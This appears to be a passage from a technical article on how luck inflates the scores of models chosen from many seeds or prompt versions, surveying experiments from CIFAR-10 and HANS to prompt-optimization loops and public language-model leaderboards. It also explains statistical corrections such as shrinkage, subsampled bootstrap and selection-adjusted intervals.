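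### When a wide range is evidence of real differences

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds. Accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. In another 500 runs with longer training, the spread stopped shrinking once accuracy had levelled off. Picard concluded that some seeds are "intrinsically better than others".

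Neither the range of Picard's scores nor a stable lead on one test set shows that some runs are truly better than others. The range depends heavily on the number of runs. The highest and lowest of 10,000 normal draws are on average 7.7 standard deviations apart, which for Picard's scores is 1.8 points, almost exactly the observed range. The range therefore adds no evidence beyond the standard deviation. A stable lead can be entirely luck. The model is scored on the same images each time, so luck with those images does not fade with further training.

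Jordan's results suggest that most of the variance in Picard's scores was luck. Luck gave Jordan's runs a standard deviation of 0.145 points on the same test set at an error rate of 5.6%. If the variance from luck grows in proportion to the error rate, the standard deviation would be about 0.19 points at Picard's 10%, which would account for roughly 70% of the observed variance. This is a rough extrapolation between two training recipes, but Picard's scores alone cannot rule it out. Picard also fine-tuned three pretrained models on ImageNet with 50 seeds each and found standard deviations of about 0.1 points, close to the 0.118 that Jordan observed for a pipeline with a true spread of 0.034.

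Calling a *seed* good is also misleading. When Jordan changed a single starting weight by 0.1% and kept the same seed, the new model disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for two models trained with different seeds. One trained model may really be better than another, but its seed is unlikely to be worth reusing after any change to the pipeline.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found a much wider range of stress-test scores in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT-base 100 times on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. The runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI items.

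Luck could explain most of that 1.2-point range. Any two runs gave the same label on 93.1% of the 9,815 items, so they differed in correctness on at most 6.9%. The noise specific to each run's score therefore has a standard deviation of at most 0.19 points. If 100 equally good runs had that much noise, their scores would span 0.9 points on average.

The same 100 models were then tested on HANS, a stress test for shortcuts such as assuming that a sentence follows from any other that contains the same words. One of its constructions swaps subject and object. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on this construction ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 percentage points.

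If all 100 models had a true score of 19%, the variance from luck would be at most 0.19 × 0.81 / n, where n is the number of test items. A standard deviation of 17 points would then require a test of only about five items, but a score of 66.2% is impossible with fewer than 65. With 65 or more items, luck would contribute a standard deviation of at most 4.9 points, so the standard deviation of the models' true scores would be at least 16 points. Selection on this construction would therefore work very well, and the best of the 100 models would keep most of its 47-point lead over the average on new sentences of the same kind.

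The difference from CIFAR-10 probably arises because the sentences in one HANS construction all pose the same problem. A model that relies on word overlap gets nearly all of them wrong, so its errors are strongly related, whereas the photographs in CIFAR-10 are difficult for different reasons. A stress test that targets a single behaviour can therefore have a large true spread if some candidates have learned the behaviour. On the HANS construction with passive sentences, all 100 models scored 4% or less, so choosing among them would achieve almost nothing.

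Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, found evidence of these differences inside the models. They took the ten best and ten worst of the 100 models on the HANS items that trap models relying on word overlap. They then joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another and tested these hybrids on ordinary MNLI items. Hybrids of two good models or two bad ones lost almost no accuracy, but hybrids of a good and a bad model lost a significant amount if the join came in the last quarter of the layers. Luck with HANS items could not cause this loss, because the hybrids were not tested on HANS.

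### Language models since 2025

Most of these experiments used models that are now old and small. Recent studies of language models show a similar pattern, with stable averages on standard benchmarks and less stable results on some narrower tests. Few studies separate true differences from luck, however.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, pretrained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Accuracy on standard multiple-choice tasks was largely consistent across seeds. The exceptions were two of the largest models, whose training had suffered sudden spikes in error. Two seeds with similar accuracy still often chose different answers: agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores for gender bias varied widely, but the researchers suspect small or poor-quality benchmarks and not real differences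 in bias. Jordan's estimator could test this suspicion, as it needs only the item-level results.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports results for three pretraining seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model. Their average scores on standard tasks were 54.0%, 54.3% and 54.5%, but their scores on BLiMP, a test of grammar, differed by up to 1.6 points. Part of this contrast may be noise, since averaging over several tasks reduces the effect of luck. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three seeds on several thousand combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training set-up. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02 on a learning score from 0 to 1, but the gap was 0.16 or more in a tenth of the combinations. The score is designed to compress differences near or below chance, so it hides some variation among models that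 have not learned a construction.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports the largest recent differences. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small language models on artificial statements about the positions of cities, varying only the seed. The final training losses were within 5% of one another. They then fine-tuned every model on a new geometric task using groups of cities from one region (the Americas or the rest of the world) and tested it on groups that mixed the two regions. Accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 models reached 30%.

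Repeated fine-tuning shows that these differences are more than luck. Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models 14 times each. Both the strong and the weak models performed consistently, and only those near the boundary varied much. Ordinary measures were little help in finding the good models. The 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss included 2 of the best 15, about what chance would give.

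Yang and Park also found signs of the effect in real language models, though it may be smaller there than in the artificial data about cities. They trained a weak seed of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to imitate the internal activations of a strong seed. The weak seed's accuracy on unfamiliar questions that require two steps of reasoning rose to 40%, compared with 26% for a control that imitated itself. D'Amour and colleagues had already found that the pretraining seed can still affect performance after fine-tuning. They pretrained BERT-large five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. The F-statistic for accuracy on misspelled text was 25. This statistic compares variation between the five groups with variation within them, and would be about 1 if the pretraining seed made no difference. A team that varies only the fine-tuning seed may therefore be choosing from a narrower range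 of models than its pipeline can produce.

Fine-tuning seeds can still matter a great deal. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and found a variation roughly twice the benchmark's sampling error of ±3.4 points. Jordan's decomposition shows that part of this spread is luck, because even a fixed set of questions favours some models by chance. The paper therefore goes too far in attributing all of the spread to training on the grounds that the 1,000 questions never changed. But this luck cannot exceed the full sampling error, so if the two figures are on the same scale, at least three-quarters of the variance reflects true differences.

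Results for subgroups are mixed. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) studied language models that process speech. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variance in one measure of the performance gap between ethnic groups, and the other factor, the level of compression, accounted for 8.3%. For gaps by gender and age, compression accounted for 87.5% and 90.8%. The seed's share includes luck with the test recordings, so it is not an estimate of how much the models truly differ in fairness.

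The effect of seeds in the largest models is less clear. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Late in training, the larger models became more alike again, but the smaller ones never did. Their predictions were less similar for rare words and for words that carry content. This suggests that scale reduces the differences on ordinary text, but a stress test may use the unusual inputs on which they persist.

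Direct measurements are scarce because they are expensive. *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines seed noise as the standard deviation of final scores across training runs. The paper notes that measuring this for large language models is too expensive, and proposes using the variation among the last few saved versions of a single run instead. This requires only one training run, but it cannot detect a lasting difference between two seeds. A team that has already fine-tuned 50 copies of a large model can apply Jordan's estimator to its own stress-test results without any more training.

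## Do winners in practice score lower on fresh items?

Winners usually score lower on fresh items, but the size of the drop varies widely. When a program chose language-model instructions by their scores on 16 items, the chosen instructions scored 13 to 20 points lower on new items. Image classifiers that researchers had compared for years on the same 50,000 photographs largely kept their ranking on new photographs. None of the researchers behind these results took the best of many seeds on a stress set and scored it again on fresh stress items, so their evidence applies to that case only indirectly.

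### Tuned classifiers

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, measured the effect of tuning a classifier and then reporting its error on data that guided the tuning. Their main classifier, kernel ridge regression, has two settings that control how closely it follows the training data. The candidates are versions of this classifier with different settings, and a program searches for the one with the lowest estimated error.

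They estimated the error rate on 13 benchmark datasets in two ways. Both used tenfold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other nine. In the flawed version, the program chose the settings once using all the data, including the parts later used for testing. In the sound version, it chose them again for each test, using only the nine training parts.

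The flawed version gave a lower error rate on every dataset. This bias ranged from 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, with a median of 0.20, which is about as large as the differences that such comparisons are meant to detect. When Cawley and Talbot compared three kinds of classifier with a sound procedure, the median gap between the best and the worst was 0.21 points. On 7 of the 13 datasets, the gap was smaller than the bias.

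A biased procedure can also make one of several tied models look like the winner. The three classifiers were statistically tied under the sound procedure. Cawley and Talbot then evaluated kernel ridge regression with a popular shortcut, which tunes the settings on only the first five training samples of a dataset and applies the median values to all the samples, including those five. With this shortcut, kernel ridge regression scored significantly better than the other two classifiers. Only part of this advantage is a winner's curse. The shortcut lowered the error rate even when no test item had influenced the settings, because the median of five noisy choices tends to be better than a single one.

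Tuning sometimes made the chosen model itself worse. A more flexible version of the classifier has a separate setting for each input feature and includes the simple version as a special case, so its best possible performance is at least as good. On the *heart* dataset, the flexible version looked better during tuning, but its test error was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple one. Many of the flexible version's possible settings are far worse than the simple default, and noise in the score can make one of them look best. Choosing among seeds carries less of this risk, because an unlucky choice is usually an ordinary candidate.

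### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang tested selection on much smaller sets. In their experiments, a language model from the Qwen family answers questions under a written instruction, which it then tries to improve. Each round has three steps:

1. The model reads its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and writes four new versions.
2. A program scores the new versions on a *selection set*, the items used for choosing, which contains 16, 64 or 256 items.
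3. The program keeps the best new version if it scores higher than the current instruction. Hu and Tang call this rule *greedy* acceptance.

The loop runs for 20 rounds on the same selection set. Another 600 items, not used for selection or feedback, measure how good each final instruction is. The tasks are sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

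Hu and Tang wrote down five hypotheses in a dated plan before the main study. They tested them on four pairings of model and task, with eight runs per condition. They finished the analysis script ten minutes after the study began, when 16 of the 336 runs were complete. The table gives the average inflation of the final instruction under greedy acceptance, in percentage points. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

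| Model and task | 16 items | 64 items | 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 |

As hypothesized, inflation fell as the selection set grew. The reduction from 16 to 256 items was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77 (p = 0.058). Banking77 also gave the clearest example of false progress: with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points over the run, while accuracy on the 600 held-out items fell by 0.6 points.

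The other four hypotheses did less well:

- Larger selection sets were supposed to produce better instructions. On TREC they did, by 10.5 points for the small model and 6.4 for the large one. On GSM8K the difference was 1.6 points, with a standard error of 2.2.
- Greedy acceptance with 16 items was supposed to damage accuracy on Banking77, as it had appeared to do in three earlier runs. The loss of 0.6 points in the new runs was too small to distinguish from zero.
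- A stricter acceptance rule, with a threshold based on a pilot study, was supposed to beat greedy acceptance. With 16 items, it ended 2.1 points behind (p = 0.06).
- *Select-then-confirm* was also supposed to beat greedy acceptance. It picks the best version on half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the current instruction on the other half. With 16 items, it ended 1.6 points behind on average, which is within the noise, and 6.4 points behind for the large model on TREC.

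The failure of select-then-confirm is weak evidence against confirmation sets, because the rule was tested under poor conditions. Each half contained only eight items, too few to recognise most real improvements. For the large model on TREC, the rule accepted 10 new versions over the eight runs, compared with 19 under greedy acceptance. The loop also reused both halves in every round, so the confirming items were fresh only in the first. Inflation for that model on TREC was 17.5 points, no lower than under greedy acceptance.

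In a separate exploratory analysis, Hu and Tang drew fresh items for every decision. With 16 items, greedy decisions lowered true accuracy by 0.47 points on average, while select-then-confirm decisions raised it by 0.06. A confirmation step can therefore prevent bad choices without improving a whole run that reuses the same items.

### Predicted and observed shrinkage

The same experiments test the formulas for inflation. In some runs, Hu and Tang scored every new version on the 600 held-out items, not just those the loop kept. They then split the items at random into a pretend selection set and a remainder, chose each round's best version on the pretend set, and compared that version's lead over the round's average between the two parts. They repeated this 200 times in each of nine settings, with pretend sets of 8 to 256 items.

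With 16 items, the winners kept between 1% and 51% of their measured lead, depending on the setting. Under the normal model, this fraction should equal the reliability. The model's predictions were off by an average of 0.064 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.034 when Hu and Tang replaced the bell curve with the actual distribution of quality, which included a few disastrous versions. Because they took the formula's inputs from the same data, the close fit shows that the model has the right form but doesn't show that a team could forecast the fraction in advance.

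Forecasting how much the gain would be overstated proved harder. For versions accepted in the first round of ordinary runs, Hu and Tang based their prediction on an earlier pilot study and the noise in the selection scores.

| Selection items | Observed overstatement | Predicted overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 points | 9.0 points |
| 64 | 3.2 points | 3.8 points |
| 256 | 0.1 points | 1.3 points |

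The predicted and observed averages agree well, but the predictions for individual settings can be far off. With 16 items, the prediction for Banking77 was 7.0 points and the observed value was 12.9. For the small model on TREC, the prediction was 5.9 and the observed value was 1.9. Each of these comparisons uses only four to six accepted versions. Hu and Tang also devised this analysis after the main study, so it is weaker evidence than the planned tests.

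### What carries over to choosing among seeds

The first round most resembles a choice among seeds, because the program chooses once, using items that no earlier choice has used. In later rounds, the current instruction has been chosen partly through luck on the selection set, and a new version has to beat that lucky score on the same items. With 16 items, later acceptances therefore added 5.2 points of new overstatement instead of the 9.7 given by the formula for fresh items.

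Inflation still accumulated over the rounds. With 16 items, inflation relative to the starting instruction averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points in rounds 11 to 20. A team avoids this accumulation if it scores 50 finished seeds once instead of repeatedly returning to the same stress set.

Unlike new seeds, new instructions also tend to be worse than the ones they replace, and they often vary much more in quality. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the setting, and their true spread within a round was as high as 9.5 points. The formulas still apply to seeds, but the percentages from these loops don't show how much inflation a team should expect among them.

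A single choice can inflate the winner's score substantially. In the worked case of 50 seeds, the expected inflation with 256 stress items is 4.0 points, near the top of the range that Hu and Tang observed after 20 rounds with that many items. Luck has a larger effect when the program chooses among 50 candidates at once than when it chooses among four.

Hu and Tang's tests of MIPROv2, an existing program for improving instructions, are closer to the seed case. MIPROv2 writes a fixed pool of 16 instructions and searches it for the one with the best validation score. With 16 validation items, its choice on Banking77 appeared to be 5.0 points better than the starting instruction but was 1.6 points worse. On TREC, the apparent gain was 11.2 points and the real gain was 5.8. With 256 items, the apparent gain on TREC was 12.1 points and the real gain was 11.4.

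On TREC with 16 items, the normal formula predicted an overstatement of 9.0 points, but the observed value was 5.5. Ties may be one reason, since in three of the ten runs with 16 items, six to nine instructions shared the top score and MIPROv2 kept the starting one. The formula assumes continuous scores, so it works poorly when so few items separate the candidates.

The problem persisted when Hu and Tang asked a newer, better model, Qwen3.5-4B, to improve a competent instruction. Scores on the 16 selection items rose by 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while scores on the held-out items changed by −1.5 and +0.2 points.

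### Large benchmarks that survived heavy reuse

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from image recognition. Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, carefully following the original procedure, and re-scored the published models. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) reports that accuracy generally dropped on the new sets, but models that did better on the old sets also did better on the new ones.

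The newest models did not lose the most, even though their designers had had the most time to adapt to the old test set. This suggests that years of reuse did not cause the drop. Somewhat harder photographs more easily explain a drop that affects all models. The drop matters for anyone who quotes the old scores as forecasts, but it does not change which model to choose.

On Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, contestants see their scores on one part of the test data throughout a competition, and their scores on a separate part, used only once, decide the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two rankings in 120 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The competitions covered many kinds of data and model, so ImageNet is not the only case in which a test set stays reliable after repeated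 use.

### Why similar models overfit less

Mania and colleagues offer an explanation based on the *similarity* of two models, which is the probability that both are right or both are wrong on a random item. The average similarity among 66 ImageNet models was 0.85, whereas models with the same accuracies but unrelated mistakes would have averaged 0.62. When models are similar, a test set that happens to favor one usually favors the others too, so testing another model adds little chance of a lucky score.

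They turn this into a guarantee for *k* models that researchers fix before seeing a test set of *n* items. The probability that at least one observed score differs from its true score by ε or more is at most

2N × exp(−nε²/2) + 2k × exp(−(nε/4) × ln(1 + ε/(4(1 − η)))).

Here η is a chosen level of similarity, and N is the number of models in a small reference group. Each of the *k* models must have a similarity of at least η to one reference that is at least as accurate and to another that is no more accurate. The first term limits the errors of the references. The second limits how much any other model's score can differ from theirs, and it shrinks as η approaches 1. Testing more models increases only the second term if the same references still suffice.

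Mania and colleagues used sharper numerical calculations instead of this formula to estimate how many models researchers could test on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and still have a 95% chance that every score is within 1 point of the truth. The answer is 257,397 under a standard calculation that ignores similarity, and about four times as many if the models have a similarity of 0.85. It rises to around 100 million if all the models also get the same easy photographs right and make independent mistakes on the rest, though real models only roughly fit that last assumption.

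They see similarity as one of several explanations that probably work together. Another is that tasks with many possible answers are harder to overfit. ImageNet models choose among a thousand categories, but many stress tests have only two possible answers, so they would get less of this protection.

### Small stress sets and near-equal candidates

The guarantee is nearly useless for 500 stress items. In the worked case, the similarity is 0.8 and the best and worst candidates can serve as references for all the others, so N is 2. At 95% confidence, the formula then guarantees only that every score is within 24 points of its true value. A standard bound that ignores similarity is tighter, at 8.7 points, because the constants in the new formula are loose. Сharper calculations could not guarantee the 1-point accuracy that Mania and colleagues considered for ImageNet, because even a single candidate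 with a true score of 80% has less than an even chance of scoring between 79% and 81% on 500 items.

According to the normal model, ImageNet held up so well because its test set is large and the published models were very unequal. With 50,000 photographs and a similarity of 0.85, each model's own error has a standard deviation of only 0.12 points. If researchers tested a million equally good models without learning from earlier scores, the winner's inflation would average about 0.6 points. The published models differed by far more than that, so luck could rarely change their order. By comparison, the expected inflation for 50 equally good candidates on 500 stress items is 3.2 points.

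Jordan's split of the CIFAR-10 test photographs showed that even large test sets can fail to rank near-equal models reliably. A benchmark can rank ten years of architectures correctly and still be almost useless for choosing the best seed of one architecture.

In the worked case, similarity between the candidates' mistakes lowers the expected inflation to 2.6 points, from the 3.5 points expected if their mistakes were unrelated. But greater similarity does not necessarily make the choice more reliable, because it also limits how much the candidates can truly differ. Two candidates that differ in correctness on 2% of items cannot be more than 2 points apart in true accuracy. The choice becomes more reliable only if the noise shrinks by more than the true spread does.

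A team can measure the effect in its own results by repeating Hu and Tang's random splits. It divides its stress items into two halves, picks the best candidate on one half, scores it on the other, and averages the results over many splits. In the worked case, the winner on 250 items would lead the group by about 5.0 points on the half used to choose it and by 1.0 on the other half, an inflation of 4.0 points. Inflation would be smaller with the full set of 500 items, because selection is more accurate with more items. The average would remain uncertain however many times the team repeated the split, because every split uses the same items and the same 50 candidates.

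## Can the winner's score be corrected without new items?

A team can remove most of the average inflation using only the results it already has. The methods for doing this estimate how much of a typical winner's lead is luck and subtract that amount. They cannot measure how lucky this particular winner was, or whether the whole stress set was unusually easy, so the corrected score is still uncertain by more than a point in the worked case. When all scores are equally noisy, the correction lowers the winner's forecast score, but the same model still ranks first.

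### Shrinking scores towards the average

Statisticians call *shrinkage* towards the group average *empirical Bayes* when they estimate the amount of shrinkage from the scores themselves. A team needs the table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each item and a column for each candidate:

1. Calculate each candidate's score, and then the average and variance of those scores.
2. Estimate the variance of the true scores with Jordan's formula, which subtracts the variance expected from luck. If the result is negative, use zero.
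3. Divide the estimated true variance by the observed variance. This is the reliability.
4. Replace each score with: average + reliability × (score − average).

In the worked case, the reliability is 1/3, so the winner's 83.9% becomes 80 + 3.9/3 = 81.3%, which is its average true score.

The team can only roughly estimate the reliability from 50 candidates. If the estimated true variance were one standard error too low or too high (0.4 or 1.6 instead of 1), the corrected score would be about 80.7% or 81.7%. Even if the team knew the reliability exactly, a 95% range for the winner's true score would run from about 78.6% to 84.0%. Most of that width comes from the shared error, which the correction can't remove because it moves the group average along with every score.

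Berman and colleagues give the version of the formula for scores with unequal noise, in which each option has its own reliability:

reliability of option k = true variance / (true variance + squared standard error of option k).

They wrote it for experiments in which each treatment has its own participants. Candidates that answer the same items need a different noise term, because the error they share does not create differences between their scores. A team that used the ordinary standard error of 1.8 points would attribute a variance of 3.2 to luck, which is more than the observed variance of 3. It would conclude that the candidates were identical and shrink the winner's score to 80%, which is 1.3 points too low on average. Step 2 avoids this because Jordan's formula includes only the luck that differs between candidates.

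When some scores are noisier than others, shrinkage can also change which candidate ranks first. For example, a 2-point lead on 5,000 items outranked a 3.5-point lead on 500 after shrinkage.

Shrinkage works best when the candidates form a single cluster. Berman and colleagues warn that it can pull a winner down too far when one option really is much better than the rest, and that the estimate of the true variance is poor when there are only a few options.

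### Subtracting the luck expected of the highest score

McLatchie and Vehtari's order-statistic correction is quicker because it needs only the spread of the scores and the number of candidates. The team multiplies the spread by κ (2.25 for 50 candidates) and subtracts the result from the winner's score.

The size of the correction depends on which spread the team uses. In the worked case, the observed scores have a standard deviation of 1.73 points, which gives a correction of 3.9 points and returns the winner to the group average of 80%. Using only each candidate's own error of 1.4 points gives a correction of 3.2 points and a corrected score of 80.7%. Both corrected scores are below the winner's average true score of 81.3% because both corrections treat the candidates as equally good. This makes them more useful as a cautious check than as a forecast. A lead over the group average of well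 above 3.9 points would suggest that at least one candidate is better than the others.

### Resampling fewer items than the test contains

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the inflation by repeating the selection many times on resampled items. Their method is a form of *bootstrap*, which treats the existing items as if they were the whole population and draws new test sets from them. A candidate's score on the full stress set then plays the part of its true score, so the team can measure how much each resample flatters its winner. For a stress set of N items:

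1. Choose a smaller number, m. Xu and colleagues use N to the power 0.9, rounded down, which is 268 for 500 items.
2. Draw m items at random with replacement, keeping every candidate's result on each item drawn.
3. Find the candidate with the highest score on the drawn items, and subtract its score on the full set from its score on the draw.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times and average the differences.
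5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because a smaller test has more luck in it, and subtract the result from the winner's original score.

For example, if the winner of one resample scores 86% on the 268 drawn items and 82% on the full 500, the average includes a 4-point gap for that resample. With m = 268, the multiplier in step 5 is 0.73.

The ordinary bootstrap draws N items instead of m, and it underestimates the inflation when candidates are nearly tied. Suppose two candidates are equally good but one leads by 2 points through luck. The resamples are drawn from the same items, so the 2-point gap carries over as if it were real. The candidates then swap places less often than they would on fresh test sets, and the resampled winner benefits less from luck. Drawing fewer items adds noise, which makes the gap matter less.

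The normal model shows how much this matters in the worked case. The observed scores have a variance of 3, and drawing m items adds a variance of 2N/m from luck. After the rescaling in step 5, the average correction is

κ × 2 / √(3m/N + 2).

| Items drawn (m) | Average correction |
|---|---|
| 500 (ordinary bootstrap) | 2.0 points |
| 268 (Xu and colleagues' default) | 2.4 points |
| 167 | 2.6 points |
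| 41 | 3.0 points |

The average inflation is 2.6 points, so drawing 167 items would be exactly right. That is one-third of the stress set, which matches the reliability because only a third of the observed variance is real, and cutting m to a third of N triples the noise, restoring the original 2-to-1 ratio of luck to real differences. The best m therefore depends on the reliability, the same unknown quantity that shrinkage depends on, though a poor choice does limited harm here.

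If all the candidates are equally good, the same calculation shows that the ordinary bootstrap estimates the inflation at only 71% of its true size, however many items the test contains. The default estimates it at 81% with 500 items and 86% with 50,000.

Xu and colleagues prove that their correction removes the main part of the bias as the test grows. They assume that models fall into tiers, with exact ties within each tier and clear gaps between them, and that m grows more slowly than N. They describe the exact ties as an idealisation. The items must be independent draws from one source, but the models' results on any one item can be related in any way, so the proof allows for models that share most of their mistakes.

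They also tested choices of m on simulated benchmarks. When the models' true scores differed, their default was within 8% of the lowest typical error. When all the models were tied, a smaller m did better. For 50 tied models with a true accuracy of 75% on 500 items, the typical error across the whole ranking was 0.63 points with the default and 0.46 with the best m, between 22 and 41 items. A team that suspects its seeds hardly differ in true accuracy has reason to choose a smaller m.

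### Evidence from public leaderboards

Xu and colleagues applied the correction to 14 public benchmarks of language models. The estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and was above 1 point on seven benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 points |
| Tau2, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 points |
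| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.90 points |
| Tau2, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.2% | 0.18 points |
| WildBench, user requests | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.09 points |

The two largest corrections come from the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, two systems tied for first place, and the correction of 0.90 is the average for first and second place. The correction for first place alone is 1.12. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

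The resamples also show how uncertain the order is. The two SWE-bench leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of resamples, and the third-place system came first in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues group systems whose plausible ranks overlap, and their leading group on this benchmark contains 13 systems.

These corrections are estimates, so Xu and colleagues checked them by splitting each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times. They ranked and corrected the models on one half and scored the same models on the other. Averaged across benchmarks, the gap between the winner's two scores was 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after. Both figures are larger than they would be for the full benchmarks, because luck affects scores more on a test half the size.

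The correction worked much better on some benchmarks than on others. On SWE-bench Verified, it reduced the error from 1.96 to 0.18 points. On LiveBench instruction following, where each half had only 25 tasks, the winner's score was overstated by 7.8 points and the correction removed 4.6 of them. The correction made the average error larger in size on two benchmarks, changing it from 0.22 to −0.41 points on Tau2 telecom and from 0.24 to −0.61 on the pooled LiveBench tasks. Both have a leader well ahead of the rest, so there was little inflation to remove.

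Xu and colleagues compared several corrections by simulating 100 benchmarks that resembled SWE-bench Verified and for which the true scores were known. They measured the error in the winner's score in percentage points. The typical error is the root mean square, which counts both bias and random variation.

| Correction | Average error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.41 | 1.97 |
| Bootstrap with fewer items | +0.21 | 1.55 |
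| Ordinary bootstrap | +0.46 | 1.62 |
| Shrinkage | +1.10 | 1.75 |
| Repeated half-splits | +0.06 | 1.64 |

The bootstrap with fewer items cut the bias by 85% but the typical error by only about a fifth. Most of the remaining error is the luck of the particular test, which varies around its average and which no method can observe.

Shrinkage did poorly here, probably because of the models rather than a flaw in the idea. Xu and colleagues fitted one distribution to all 173 systems, which range from weak to strong. Nearly all the variance therefore comes from real differences between systems, so the formula hardly moves any score, even though the leaders are close together. Their version also ignored the similarity between models' mistakes. Fifty seeds from one pipeline are much closer to the single cluster that shrinkage assumes, so this result is weak evidence of how well it would work for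 them.

### Intervals that allow for the selection

A corrected score needs a margin of error, but the usual 95% interval is misleading for a winner. In the worked case, that interval around 83.9% runs from 80.7% to 87.1%. Under the normal model, such intervals contain the winner's true score only about two-thirds of the time.

Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey developed a *conditional* interval, which Berman and colleagues describe and test. It accounts for the fact that the winner's score had to be higher than the runner-up's. For each possible true score, the calculation starts with the bell curve of scores that could be observed and removes the part below the runner-up's score. The 95% interval contains every true score for which the winner's observed score falls between the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the remaining curve. The corrected estimate is the true score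 that puts the observed score at the median of that curve.

Suppose the winner scores 84% and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The results depend heavily on the runner-up:

| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 84.0% | 81.1% to 86.7% |
| 83.0% | 83.1% | 76.5% to 86.6% |
| 83.8% | 77.4% | 47.8% to 85.8% |

When the winner is 4 points ahead, the interval is almost the same as the ordinary one, which runs from 81.3% to 86.7%, because a candidate that good would probably have won anyway. The interval is nearly useless when the winner is ahead by a single item in 500. A much weaker candidate would be very unlikely to beat 83.8%, but if it did, it would probably do so only narrowly, so a narrow win does little to rule out very low true scores. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's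 Curse*, note that these intervals have infinite expected length.

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey's *hybrid* method limits how far the interval can extend. The team first builds intervals wide enough that all of them very likely contain their candidates' true scores, then does the conditional calculation using only true scores inside the winner's interval. If the first step allows a 0.5% chance that any of the 50 candidates' intervals misses its true score, the hybrid interval cannot extend below about 78.6% in this example. The method assumes normal errors whose variances and correlations the team knows or can estimate.

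Zrnic and Fithian offer an alternative, the *zoom correction*, which works with other error distributions and with any relationship between the candidates' errors. It asks which candidates could plausibly have won and allows only for those. The team tests one possible true score for the winner, *t*, at a time:

1. Give each other candidate the assumed true score ⅔ × its observed score + ⅓ × *t*, or *t* itself if that is lower.
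2. Simulate the errors in all the scores many times. In each simulation, ignore any error smaller than half the gap between that candidate's assumed true score and *t*, and record the largest error left.
3. Find the value that 95% of these largest errors do not exceed. Keep *t* if it is within that distance of the winner's observed score.

The interval runs from the lowest to the highest *t* kept.

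Candidates far behind the winner hardly affect the width, because step 2 leaves out nearly all their errors. With independent errors of 1.4 points, the interval extends about 4.6 points either side of the winner when 50 candidates are in contention, 3.6 points when five are, and 2.7 points when the winner is far ahead of the rest. The last figure is the ordinary margin of error, so choosing a clear winner from a large group does not widen its interval. The method helps little when seeds are nearly equal. In the worked case, none of the 50 candidates is usually far enough behind to drop out, so the interval is as wide as one that covers all of them at once.

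Berman and colleagues propose another interval, based on empirical likelihood. Their method first tests whether the top options are nearly tied and, if they are, uses a cut-off suited to ties. In their simulations, the interval contained the true value about as often as intended, including for right-or-wrong outcomes, where the hybrid interval contained it too rarely in small samples. Their proof covers the true score of the option that is actually best, which may not be the one that won. Their experiments also gave each option its own participants, so a team would have to adapt the method before using it for candidates that share a stress set.

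### When a correction makes the estimate worse

A correction is a noisy estimate, so subtracting it can add more error than it removes. Berman and colleagues measured this trade-off in simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants. They varied the gap between the treatments, measured in standard deviations of individual outcomes.

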